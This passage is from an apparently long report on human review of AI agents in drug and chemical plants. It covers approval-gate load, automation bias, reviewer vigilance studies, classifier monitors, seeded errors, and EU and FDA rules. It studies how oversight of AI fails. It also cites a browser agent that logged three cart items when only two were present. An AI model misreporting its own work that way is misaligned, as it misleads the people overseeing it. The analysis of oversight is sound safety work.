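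If a second reviewer shared the queue of 11.5 requests an hour, the average delay would fall from two hours to between six and seven minutes. Each reviewer would be busy less than half the time. Managers may see the rest as idle time to be cut, but that spare capacity keeps the delay short.

### When the reviewer misses the error

The expected number of wrong actions that pass a gate is

requests × AI error rate × share of errors missed.

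At ten requests an hour, a production line that runs around the clock generates 240 requests a day. If 1% are wrong and the reviewer misses one error in ten, a wrong action gets through about every four days. If the reviewer misses half the errors, more than one gets through each day.

The share of errors that approvers miss depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If a better AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, each of three shifts would see a wrong request about once in 12 days, and people who hardly ever find an error tend to stop looking for one. If the share they miss rises from half to 95%, the number of wrong actions getting through still falls, but about fivefold instead of tenfold, and the gate stops only 5% of wrong requests.

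One part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger randomised experiment, in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters when designing approval gates, because approving usually takes one click and rejecting often requires a written reason.

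The other part is vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. The largest recent test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the programming agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

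Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also were not risking anything of their own. Still, the command was clearly dangerous, and real errors are usually harder to spot.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, in which participants tried to find errors made by an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and agent together got the answer wrong in ten of 12 attempts to compare the prices of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster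 with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Studies this small could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, the rise in false confidence is a reason not to judge a review screen by whether reviewers like it.

### What approval rates mean

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It sees such a high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

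The approval rate alone cannot show that, because if 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of them. The swapped command is much better evidence because the right answer was known. What users do to avoid the requests is also much better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and in most cases the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites another Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Some of that trust is justified, since they have seen the agent work.

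Rejection rates also depend on the kind of request. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Some of the plan rejections must have been matters of taste, since there are many acceptable ways to write a program. But they show that the same people can stop and read a request when it seems worth their time.

### From software to plants

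Most of this evidence comes from programmers, web users and paid volunteers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on overseeing AI consists largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and that little of it covers how people oversee AI at work.

Plant staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found none. An operator who signs the batch record also has more at stake than a tester in a mock-up.

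Other differences make errors harder to catch in the plant. A night shift is long, most requests look alike, and a wrong compression force is a plausible number rather than an obviously destructive command. Plant staff probably also check less when requests are frequent and nearly always right. The size of the effect does not carry over, so a manufacturer should not assume that its staff catch either 13.6% or 90% of errors. These studies do not support even the one-in-ten failure rate used for alarm responses.

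*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, concludes that human review is a control, and that its timing, its effectiveness and how it fails should be evaluated directly. It lists workload, incomplete information and badly placed gates among the factors that weaken human review.

### Warning signs

Practitioners suggest watching the reviewers' behaviour. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, O'Connell interviews two consultants from Eliquent Life Sciences. One of them, Brice Dreamer, recommends watching for a correction rate that falls to zero and for a sudden drop in review time. Stockton and colleagues recommend tracking the fraction of AI outputs that people change. All of them note that a fall could also mean the AI has improved.

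Arithmetic can at least rule out chance as the explanation for a week without corrections. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of 240 daily requests and reviewers normally catch half of the errors. They then make about eight corrections a week, and the probability of a week with none is below one in a thousand, so such a week means that something has changed. But if the AI's error rate is 0.1%, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to correct in almost one week out of five.

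The plant cannot tell from either sign what has changed. Review time is particularly ambiguous because a better screen can also shorten it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, a better screen made people faster but no more accurate. To distinguish a better AI from a tired reviewer, the plant needs to know the right answer for at least some requests. It can have a second person fully recheck a random sample, or deliberately insert errors.

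### Remedies

Asking for approval less often has the best support. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut the number of requests by 84%. The same cut would reduce a plant reviewer's load from 11.5 requests an hour to about two, and the average delay from two hours to six minutes. It would also keep the reviewer well below the 50 requests after which the testers caught hardly anything. In a plant, bounded actions serve the same purpose as the sandbox.

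Choosing which approval requests to keep is harder. One research system in the survey requests approval only for risky actions, and in controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack while losing 2% of its usefulness. Claude Code has a classifier that does this kind of screening, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced as a preview on March 24. Wang and colleagues overlook it when they say that no product had adopted such screening as of April 2026.

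However, as with protection layers that share a weakness, the actions that screening software misses may also be hard for a human reviewer to catch. In the experiment with swapped commands, the classifier missed 116. The testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with almost 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Combining the testers' reviews with the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For a drug maker, that would mean still requiring human approval for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and able to wait, such as releasing a hold on a lot or changing a master record.

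Independent evidence addresses the most common failure in the small studies. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, though the browser showed only two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a programming agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Both results show what goes wrong without independent evidence, but neither study tested whether providing it helps. It is still easy to provide at the tablet press, where the hardness tester can send its readings directly to the reviewer's screen. If the readings pass through the AI first, they are no longer independent of the account the reviewer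 is checking.

Reviewers can also keep their judgement independent of the AI's by recording it first. The reviewer would look at the hardness readings, enter the force they would choose, say 12.8 kilonewtons, and only then see the AI's 13.2. A large difference would call for a second opinion. The evidence for this is indirect. The dermatologists did worse after seeing a wrong answer, which suggests that the order matters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias. Reviews would also take longer. At eight minutes each instead of five, one person could handle only 7.5 an hour, so if ten arrived every hour, the queue would keep growing. A plant could do this for a few important decisions but not for all of them.

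The main argument for rotating reviewers is the decline from 17% to 5% over a session. A fresh reviewer might restore the higher figure, but 17% is very low, so rotation cannot fix an approval step that people do not take seriously from the start. The decline may not be all fatigue, since testers who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner. In a plant, each handover also brings in someone who has not seen how the batch has behaved so far. Rotation makes most sense where there are many requests and each can be judged alone.

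Seeded errors are deliberately wrong requests that the plant mixes in with the real ones. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each tester a single seeded error. It shows how well the method measures vigilance, but not that regular seeding improves it, although people probably look harder when they expect to find something every day.

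Seeding is a practical way to measure how many errors reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 29 seeded errors in a row, the formula for sampling defective units gives 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. At one seeded error a day, this takes about a month. Seeding also helps interpret the warning signs. If corrections of real requests fall to zero but reviewers still catch the seeded errors, the AI has probably improved. The seeded errors have to resemble real mistakes, such as a limit for the wrong strength, because staff soon learn to recognise absurd numbers. The software must also block a seeded request even if the reviewer approves it, and log it separately as a test, so that a fictitious change never appears in the record of a real batch.

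## What regulators require before, during and after an AI action

Regulators require some of these checks. A rule can apply before an AI acts, when the manufacturer tests the model and approves its limits. It can also apply during the action, or afterwards, when somebody reviews the results.

The rules also differ in legal force. Legislation binds everyone it covers. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and a manufacturer that departs from it has to convince an inspector that its own method is as good. Drafts are not binding and may change.

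The two texts that most directly address AI in medicines manufacturing are a European draft and an American warning letter to one small firm. The binding law behind both makes no exception for AI, so a manufacturer remains responsible for its product whatever software it used.

### Europe's draft annex

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a six-page draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is a group of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. The annex would be guidance, but plants outside the EU that export to it would have to take the annex as seriously as plants inside. The EU has gone further for animal medicines, for which GMP has been directly applicable law since July 16, 2026, with "shall" in place of "should",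 according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

The draft applies to critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models for these uses should be static, meaning they do not learn while in operation, and deterministic, with identical inputs always giving identical outputs. The draft explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses, but manufacturers may use them for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

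Freezing a model means that its test results still apply to the version in use, and repeatable output lets an investigator rerun the model to reproduce an error. An AI that adjusts a tablet feeder could meet both conditions and still make the wrong adjustment because of a faulty probe. The fully closed retraining loop that the syringe line's developers hope to build would not meet these conditions.

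Most of the draft concerns the period before use. A process expert must describe the intended use, including rare variations in the input, and approve that description before acceptance testing begins. The manufacturer divides the expected inputs into subgroups, such as sites or types of defect, and tests enough examples of each. People who have seen the test data should not train the model unless they are paired with a colleague who has not seen it.

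The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors miss 5% of cracked vials. To show with 95% confidence that a camera model misses fewer than 5%, the manufacturer could test it on 59 cracked vials, and it would have to catch them all. If the test allows one miss, it needs 93 vials. Repeating the test for ten types of defect would take at least 590 defective vials. The plant also needs to know how often its inspectors miss defects. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, claims that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. He gives no figures, but a plant can't know this rate if it has never tested its inspectors with known defects.

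During use, the main safeguard is a confidence threshold. The model gives each result a confidence score, and if the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of an answer. This helps only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If 2% of 10,000 vials come back undecided and a person spends ten seconds checking each, the checks add about half an hour of work. If a stricter threshold raised the share to 10%, they would add nearly three hours.

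If a model marks a vial "undecided", the vial can go into a tray for a person to inspect. A feeder, however, needs a setting at every moment, so the manufacturer has to choose a fallback, such as the last good setting. In a reactor that is losing its cooling, holding the last setting could be the worst choice. The draft's examples are models that predict or classify, and it leaves the manufacturer to decide how fast a check must act and what the equipment should do when the model gives no answer.

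Once the model is running, the manufacturer should regularly monitor its performance and check its inputs for drift. Whenever the model, the process or the physical objects the model measures change, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest the model and must fully justify any decision not to. For instance, a tablet maker that buys filler from a new supplier would have to consider whether the near-infrared probe and any model that uses its readings still work.

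### Less testing, more human review

The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The description of the intended use then has to include that person's responsibility, and the manufacturer should monitor the person's training and consistency as in any manual process. The manufacturer should also keep records of the reviews. A person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the model was tested.

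This relies most on human reviewers where the model is least tested, although in experiments reviewers often missed even obvious errors. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes how such a review can fail at a drug maker. His client used an AI tool to read reports of manufacturing deviations and propose a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable.

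When staff later compared the sites, they found that the tool had always classed one site's deviations as medium or low risk, though some should have been high. The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and lowered the risk when it did not find them. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before any new site uses the tool.

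A more attentive reviewer might still have missed this error, because it was in the pattern across reports and not in any single report. Other parts of the draft might have helped catch it. The draft lists geographical site as a possible subgroup for testing, and input monitoring should have flagged reports that contained hardly any of the expected words. The draft says much less about training data, where the fault lay, than about test data, and many commenters asked for a section on training data.

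### Reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI and language models in critical uses if there were a robust framework for managing the risk. The regulators replied that they had no position yet. ISPE had asked in its comments for a change to the rule that restricts models to deterministic, fixed ones. GMP Publishing (2026) describes opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies as one of the most significant themes of the consultation.

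By May, EMA was openly considering whether the text could focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a manufacturer can reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic. In Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of GMP inspectors, explained that the drafting group had to decide this.

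EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions EMA put to the experts. Several concern the evidence a manufacturer would need before use, such as stress tests and failure analyses, and whether anyone can demonstrate that guardrails work. EMA uses "guardrail" for measures that prevent, detect or contain a wrong output.

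EMA also asked what would ensure that a person learns of a problem in time when a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty, and how much human oversight a plant still needs with guardrails in place. It asked how guardrails can stay effective after the model changes, and what happens if they run on a supplier's computers outside the manufacturer's control.

The most far-reaching question was whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. One likely example is a decision that nobody can check independently before the patient is exposed. Some cell therapies expire before a 14-day sterility test can finish. If a language model judged from indirect evidence that such a batch was sterile, a guardrail could confirm that the model had read the right records, but not that its judgement was correct. A rapid sterility test would change this by giving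 the plant a second source of evidence in time.

EMA asked separately whether guardrails could take so much effort that a manufacturer should not use the AI at all. If a person needs 45 minutes to write a deviation report and 40 minutes to check one written by an AI, the plant saves five minutes per report and takes on a new source of error. If a person could find the errors in ten minutes, the AI would be worth considering.

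In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations lead the discussion of all six topics, including the limits of guardrails. The speakers know the plants, but their associations' members also want to use the technology. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and expected the workshop to produce a report.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on June 16, put publication in early 2027. Drapeau reported in August that the inspectors' work plan was to send a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would fit the later date. On November 4, Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion of generative AI remains the published position but is not in force.

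### Exclude the technology or judge the use?

The best argument for exclusion is that a language model can defeat several of the annex's controls at once. Drapeau makes most of this case himself, although he considers the ban beside the point:

- A manufacturer cannot inspect the enormous body of text on which a supplier trained the model. If the test cases were in it, a good score may only show that the model remembers them.
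- A language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and a false statement can consist of very likely words. A threshold for "undecided" may therefore not stop it.
- When asked to explain an answer, the model writes more text, which need not describe how it arrived at the answer.
- If the supplier hosts the model, it can change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

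These weaknesses leave human review as the main protection, and reviewers find fluent, plausible text hardest to fault. A category rule is also easy to inspect, because an inspector can establish in minutes whether a model is a language model. Judging a manufacturer's 80-page risk assessment, written by people who want to use the model, would take much longer. Excluding language models from equipment control also has little downside at present. In the distillation experiment, a conventional controller did better overall than a language model, even when a gate checked the language model's targets.

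Some of these objections concern how a manufacturer obtains the model more than what kind of model it is. A plant can run a fixed copy on its own computers, so the supplier cannot change it. With suitable hardware and settings, the plant can also make the copy give the same output each time for the same input. The draft suggests keeping test data independent by collecting them after training has finished. Deviation reports written after the plant freezes its copy cannot have been in the training data. These measures do not solve the problems with confidence and explanations.

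Repeatability also protects less than it appears to, because a deterministic model has to give the same answer only when inputs are identical, and plant readings almost never are. A frozen model might accept a vial in one photograph and reject the same vial in the next because the light had changed slightly. Such a model can meet the draft's definition and still behave unpredictably in practice, so the manufacturer has to test how it responds to small changes in the input.

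The argument for judging AI by its use starts with what the AI can do to the product. Suppose a language model reads batch records after the quality unit has reviewed them, and can only hold a batch for another look. A false alarm would delay the batch. A missed error would leave the batch no worse off than without the model, as long as the human reviewers had not become less careful because of it. The draft would probably bar this use, since the model affects the decision on a batch. Yet the draft could permit a frozen model to control a feeder using a probe that reads 15% low. That error could overdose patients if no other check caught it.

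Drapeau adds that drug makers already control things that vary, such as biological tests with scattered results and employees who may judge the same facts differently on different days. Manufacturers train these employees, define their tasks and check their performance, but nobody requires them to be deterministic. He compares this with a test in which makers of sterile drugs fill vials with nutrient medium instead of product. The test covers the room, the equipment and the operators together, so a firm can fail because of an operator's technique even if the room is perfect.

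He proposes to qualify AI in the same way, as a combination of one person, one system, one version and one task. A reviewer working under realistic time pressure would have to find planted faults, such as an invented reference or an unsupported claim about a cause. Changing any part of the combination would mean reassessing it. This kind of qualification would be far more informative than a certificate for attending an AI course.

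The comparison with people is limited, though, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. Frequent updates could also make the qualifications expire before they were much use. If 20 reviewers each use a system for three tasks, updating it requires up to 60 reassessments.

According to Drapeau, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI proposes seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible in a defined context of use. The guidance covers AI that supports regulatory decisions, so it does not settle how a plant should control an agent.

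Judging AI by its use is the better principle because the harm from an error depends on what the AI can change and what else would catch the error. But this works only if manufacturers can show that their guardrails catch errors, and they have published very little evidence of that so far. A reasonable final text would keep the exclusion as the default and allow exceptions for defined tasks when a manufacturer has supporting test results. The batch-record reader that can only hold a batch would be a good first candidate.

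### The Purolea letter

American regulators have approached AI through a single enforcement case, the FDA's warning letter to Purolea, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. BioSpace describes the letter as apparently the agency's first to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing. FDA investigators visited the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025, and the agency issued the letter on April 2, 2026.

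The FDA treated the firm's failure to review its AI-written documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), an existing rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The missing process validation was also a violation, because the requirement applies even if an AI agent's output omits it.

Purolea also lacked later checks. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. An error in an AI-written specification could therefore have reached a customer unchecked. Purolea told the FDA that it had stopped production, but products within their expiry dates were still on the market. The FDA asked how the firm would verify that those products met their specifications. By then, the remaining remedies were notifying customers and recalling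 the products.

The FDA wrote that if Purolea starts again and uses AI to help with GMP work, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised person from the quality unit. In a warning letter, the agency explains how it applies existing law to one firm. The letter makes no new law, though other firms read it closely.

Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated the demand in general terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his statement from an Inside Health Policy report. He called AI a legitimate aid, but said an expert from the quality unit must clear any output "before it can be acted upon". He also said the agency would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation. His wording makes the review an approval step, because a review after the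 action would not satisfy it.

Lawyers disagree more about the consequences of the case than about the case itself. James Boiani of the law firm Epstein Becker Green told BioSpace that he considers the case a traditional action in which AI was heavily involved, because the FDA has often cited firms whose quality units did not do their job. Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper expects guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years. IFPMA (2026), a position paper from the international drug makers' federation, notes that an FDA programme on advanced manufacturing has already made AI a priority.

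### How much review is enough?

The National Law Review article by lawyers at Boiani's firm raises the question of how much review the FDA requires. One possibility is a standard that allows less human review as the manufacturer shows that the AI is more reliable, which the lawyers think could encourage innovation. Without such a standard, quality staff have a strong reason to review everything in full, since they could be held responsible for what they miss.

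A sliding scale would work better for outputs that an AI produces in large numbers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of an AI's documents contain a serious error, a plant would have to check 299 documents in a row in full and find no serious errors. A plant that writes 50 procedures a year would need six years to do this, and the model would probably have changed several times by then, so the plant should read every procedure. A plant whose AI screens thousands of batch-record entries a week could collect the same evidence in days.

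The lawyers also suggest that the FDA could assess AI tools itself, most likely in a voluntary programme. As a loose precedent, the FDA licenses some of the reagents that laboratories use to detect bacterial toxins in injectable drugs. An FDA assessment could spare each manufacturer from validating the same tool from scratch, but it would not show that the tool suits a particular plant, as Bhandari's example of the packaging site illustrates.

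### Can a person clear every adjustment?

Applied literally, the rule in the letter and in Davis's statement would make continuous control by AI impossible, because every new feeder setting is an output that a person would have to approve. An AI that adjusts the feeder every ten seconds would propose six more settings during a one-minute review, so each approved setting would be out of date when it took effect. The rule would also be a problem for visual inspection, because a person who had to clear every AI verdict would be back to inspecting every vial.

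The FDA probably does not mean this. The letter's examples are the development of procedures and specifications, and the cited regulation concerns the approval of such documents. Ordinary controllers have changed motor speeds for decades without a signature for each change. The agency's draft on 21 CFR 211.110 also allows minor adjustments within limits that the quality unit has approved.

The rule would fit continuous control if the quality unit cleared the model and its fallback along with the limits. It would then clear a range of outputs in advance instead of each one individually. But Davis said "any output", and the 211.110 draft does not mention AI, so a manufacturer planning such a system would be wise to get the FDA's view in writing first.

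The literal rule still makes sense for outputs that change what counts as acceptable, such as a proposal to widen the feeder's range, change the drying time in the master record or change a test limit. Such a change will affect every later batch, and it can usually wait a day while someone from the quality unit reads it properly.

### Industrial control systems

Rules for plants and machinery deal more with what happens during the action. In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as the controllers on a tablet line or a reactor.

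The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The document is voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Its advice also suits chemical and drug plants, because their control equipment is much the same.

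The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. They also want plants to be able to keep running if the AI fails, and they favour designs that send data out of the control network without giving an outside AI permanent access to it. This works well for an AI that only advises, but an AI that moves valves needs some access to the network, so the plant has to restrict that access, as the accelerator staff did with their gateway.

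### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law but covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state.

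Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, but does not specify a response time. A plant could give an operator every power the article lists and still need an automatic shutdown for a reactor that would burst after two minutes.

Many production uses fall outside the high-risk class. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. It does the same for safety components in listed sectors, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Medicines manufacturing and chemical production are not listed. Article 14 would therefore not normally apply to an AI that adjusts a tablet feeder, but it could apply to a model that helps to shut down a municipal waterworks.

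Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to a National Law Review article published that month. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

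The Omnibus also clarified which safety components count as high-risk and how the Act fits with other legislation, so manufacturers have to check the amended text before relying on the 2024 categories. The Commission has since consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk AI. Arnold & Porter reports that MedTech Europe, a trade association, sees legal uncertainty for medical devices that combine fixed rules with AI. A plant that adds an AI model to a conventional safety trip might face similar uncertainty.

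### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is also binding and will apply from January 20, 2027. It concerns companies that make machines or put them on the market, and mainly protects people near the machine. An outside body will have to assess a safety component before sale if the component uses machine learning and its behaviour evolves by itself. It is less clear how far this covers a model that the maker trained and then froze.

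The regulation also prohibits a self-evolving control system from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space during operation. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Makers must also enable the machine to record data on safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

For a tablet press, this would cover an AI that decides whether the guard door may open, but not the strength of the tablets. The regulation's section on machines for pharmaceutical products deals with hygiene, such as surfaces that staff can clean. GMP still covers an overdose caused by an AI on the line.

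### The rules by moment

| Rule | Status | Before the action | During the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft guidance, final text planned for early 2027 | Use only frozen, repeatable models in critical uses; test them on independent data | Consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low; have people review outputs if testing was reduced | Monitor performance and inputs; keep records of human review; assess the need to retest after any change |
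| US GMP rules, as applied to Purolea | Binding regulations; the letter addresses one firm | Validate the process; have the quality unit clear AI output | Nothing specific to AI | Test the product and review batch records before release |
| FDA draft on 21 CFR 211.110 | Draft guidance on a binding regulation | Have the quality unit approve justified limits | Adjust within the limits; pair any process model with testing or monitoring | Review production data before approving the batch |
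| Nine agencies' principles | Voluntary guidance | Decide whether AI suits the use; test it | Keep people in charge; be able to run without the AI | Keep monitoring the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law for high-risk AI, postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Design the system for human oversight | Enable people to override it or stop it safely | Enable people to reverse its output |
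| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law, applies from January 20, 2027 | Get an outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Stay within the defined task and space; allow correction at all times | Keep data on safety decisions for a year |
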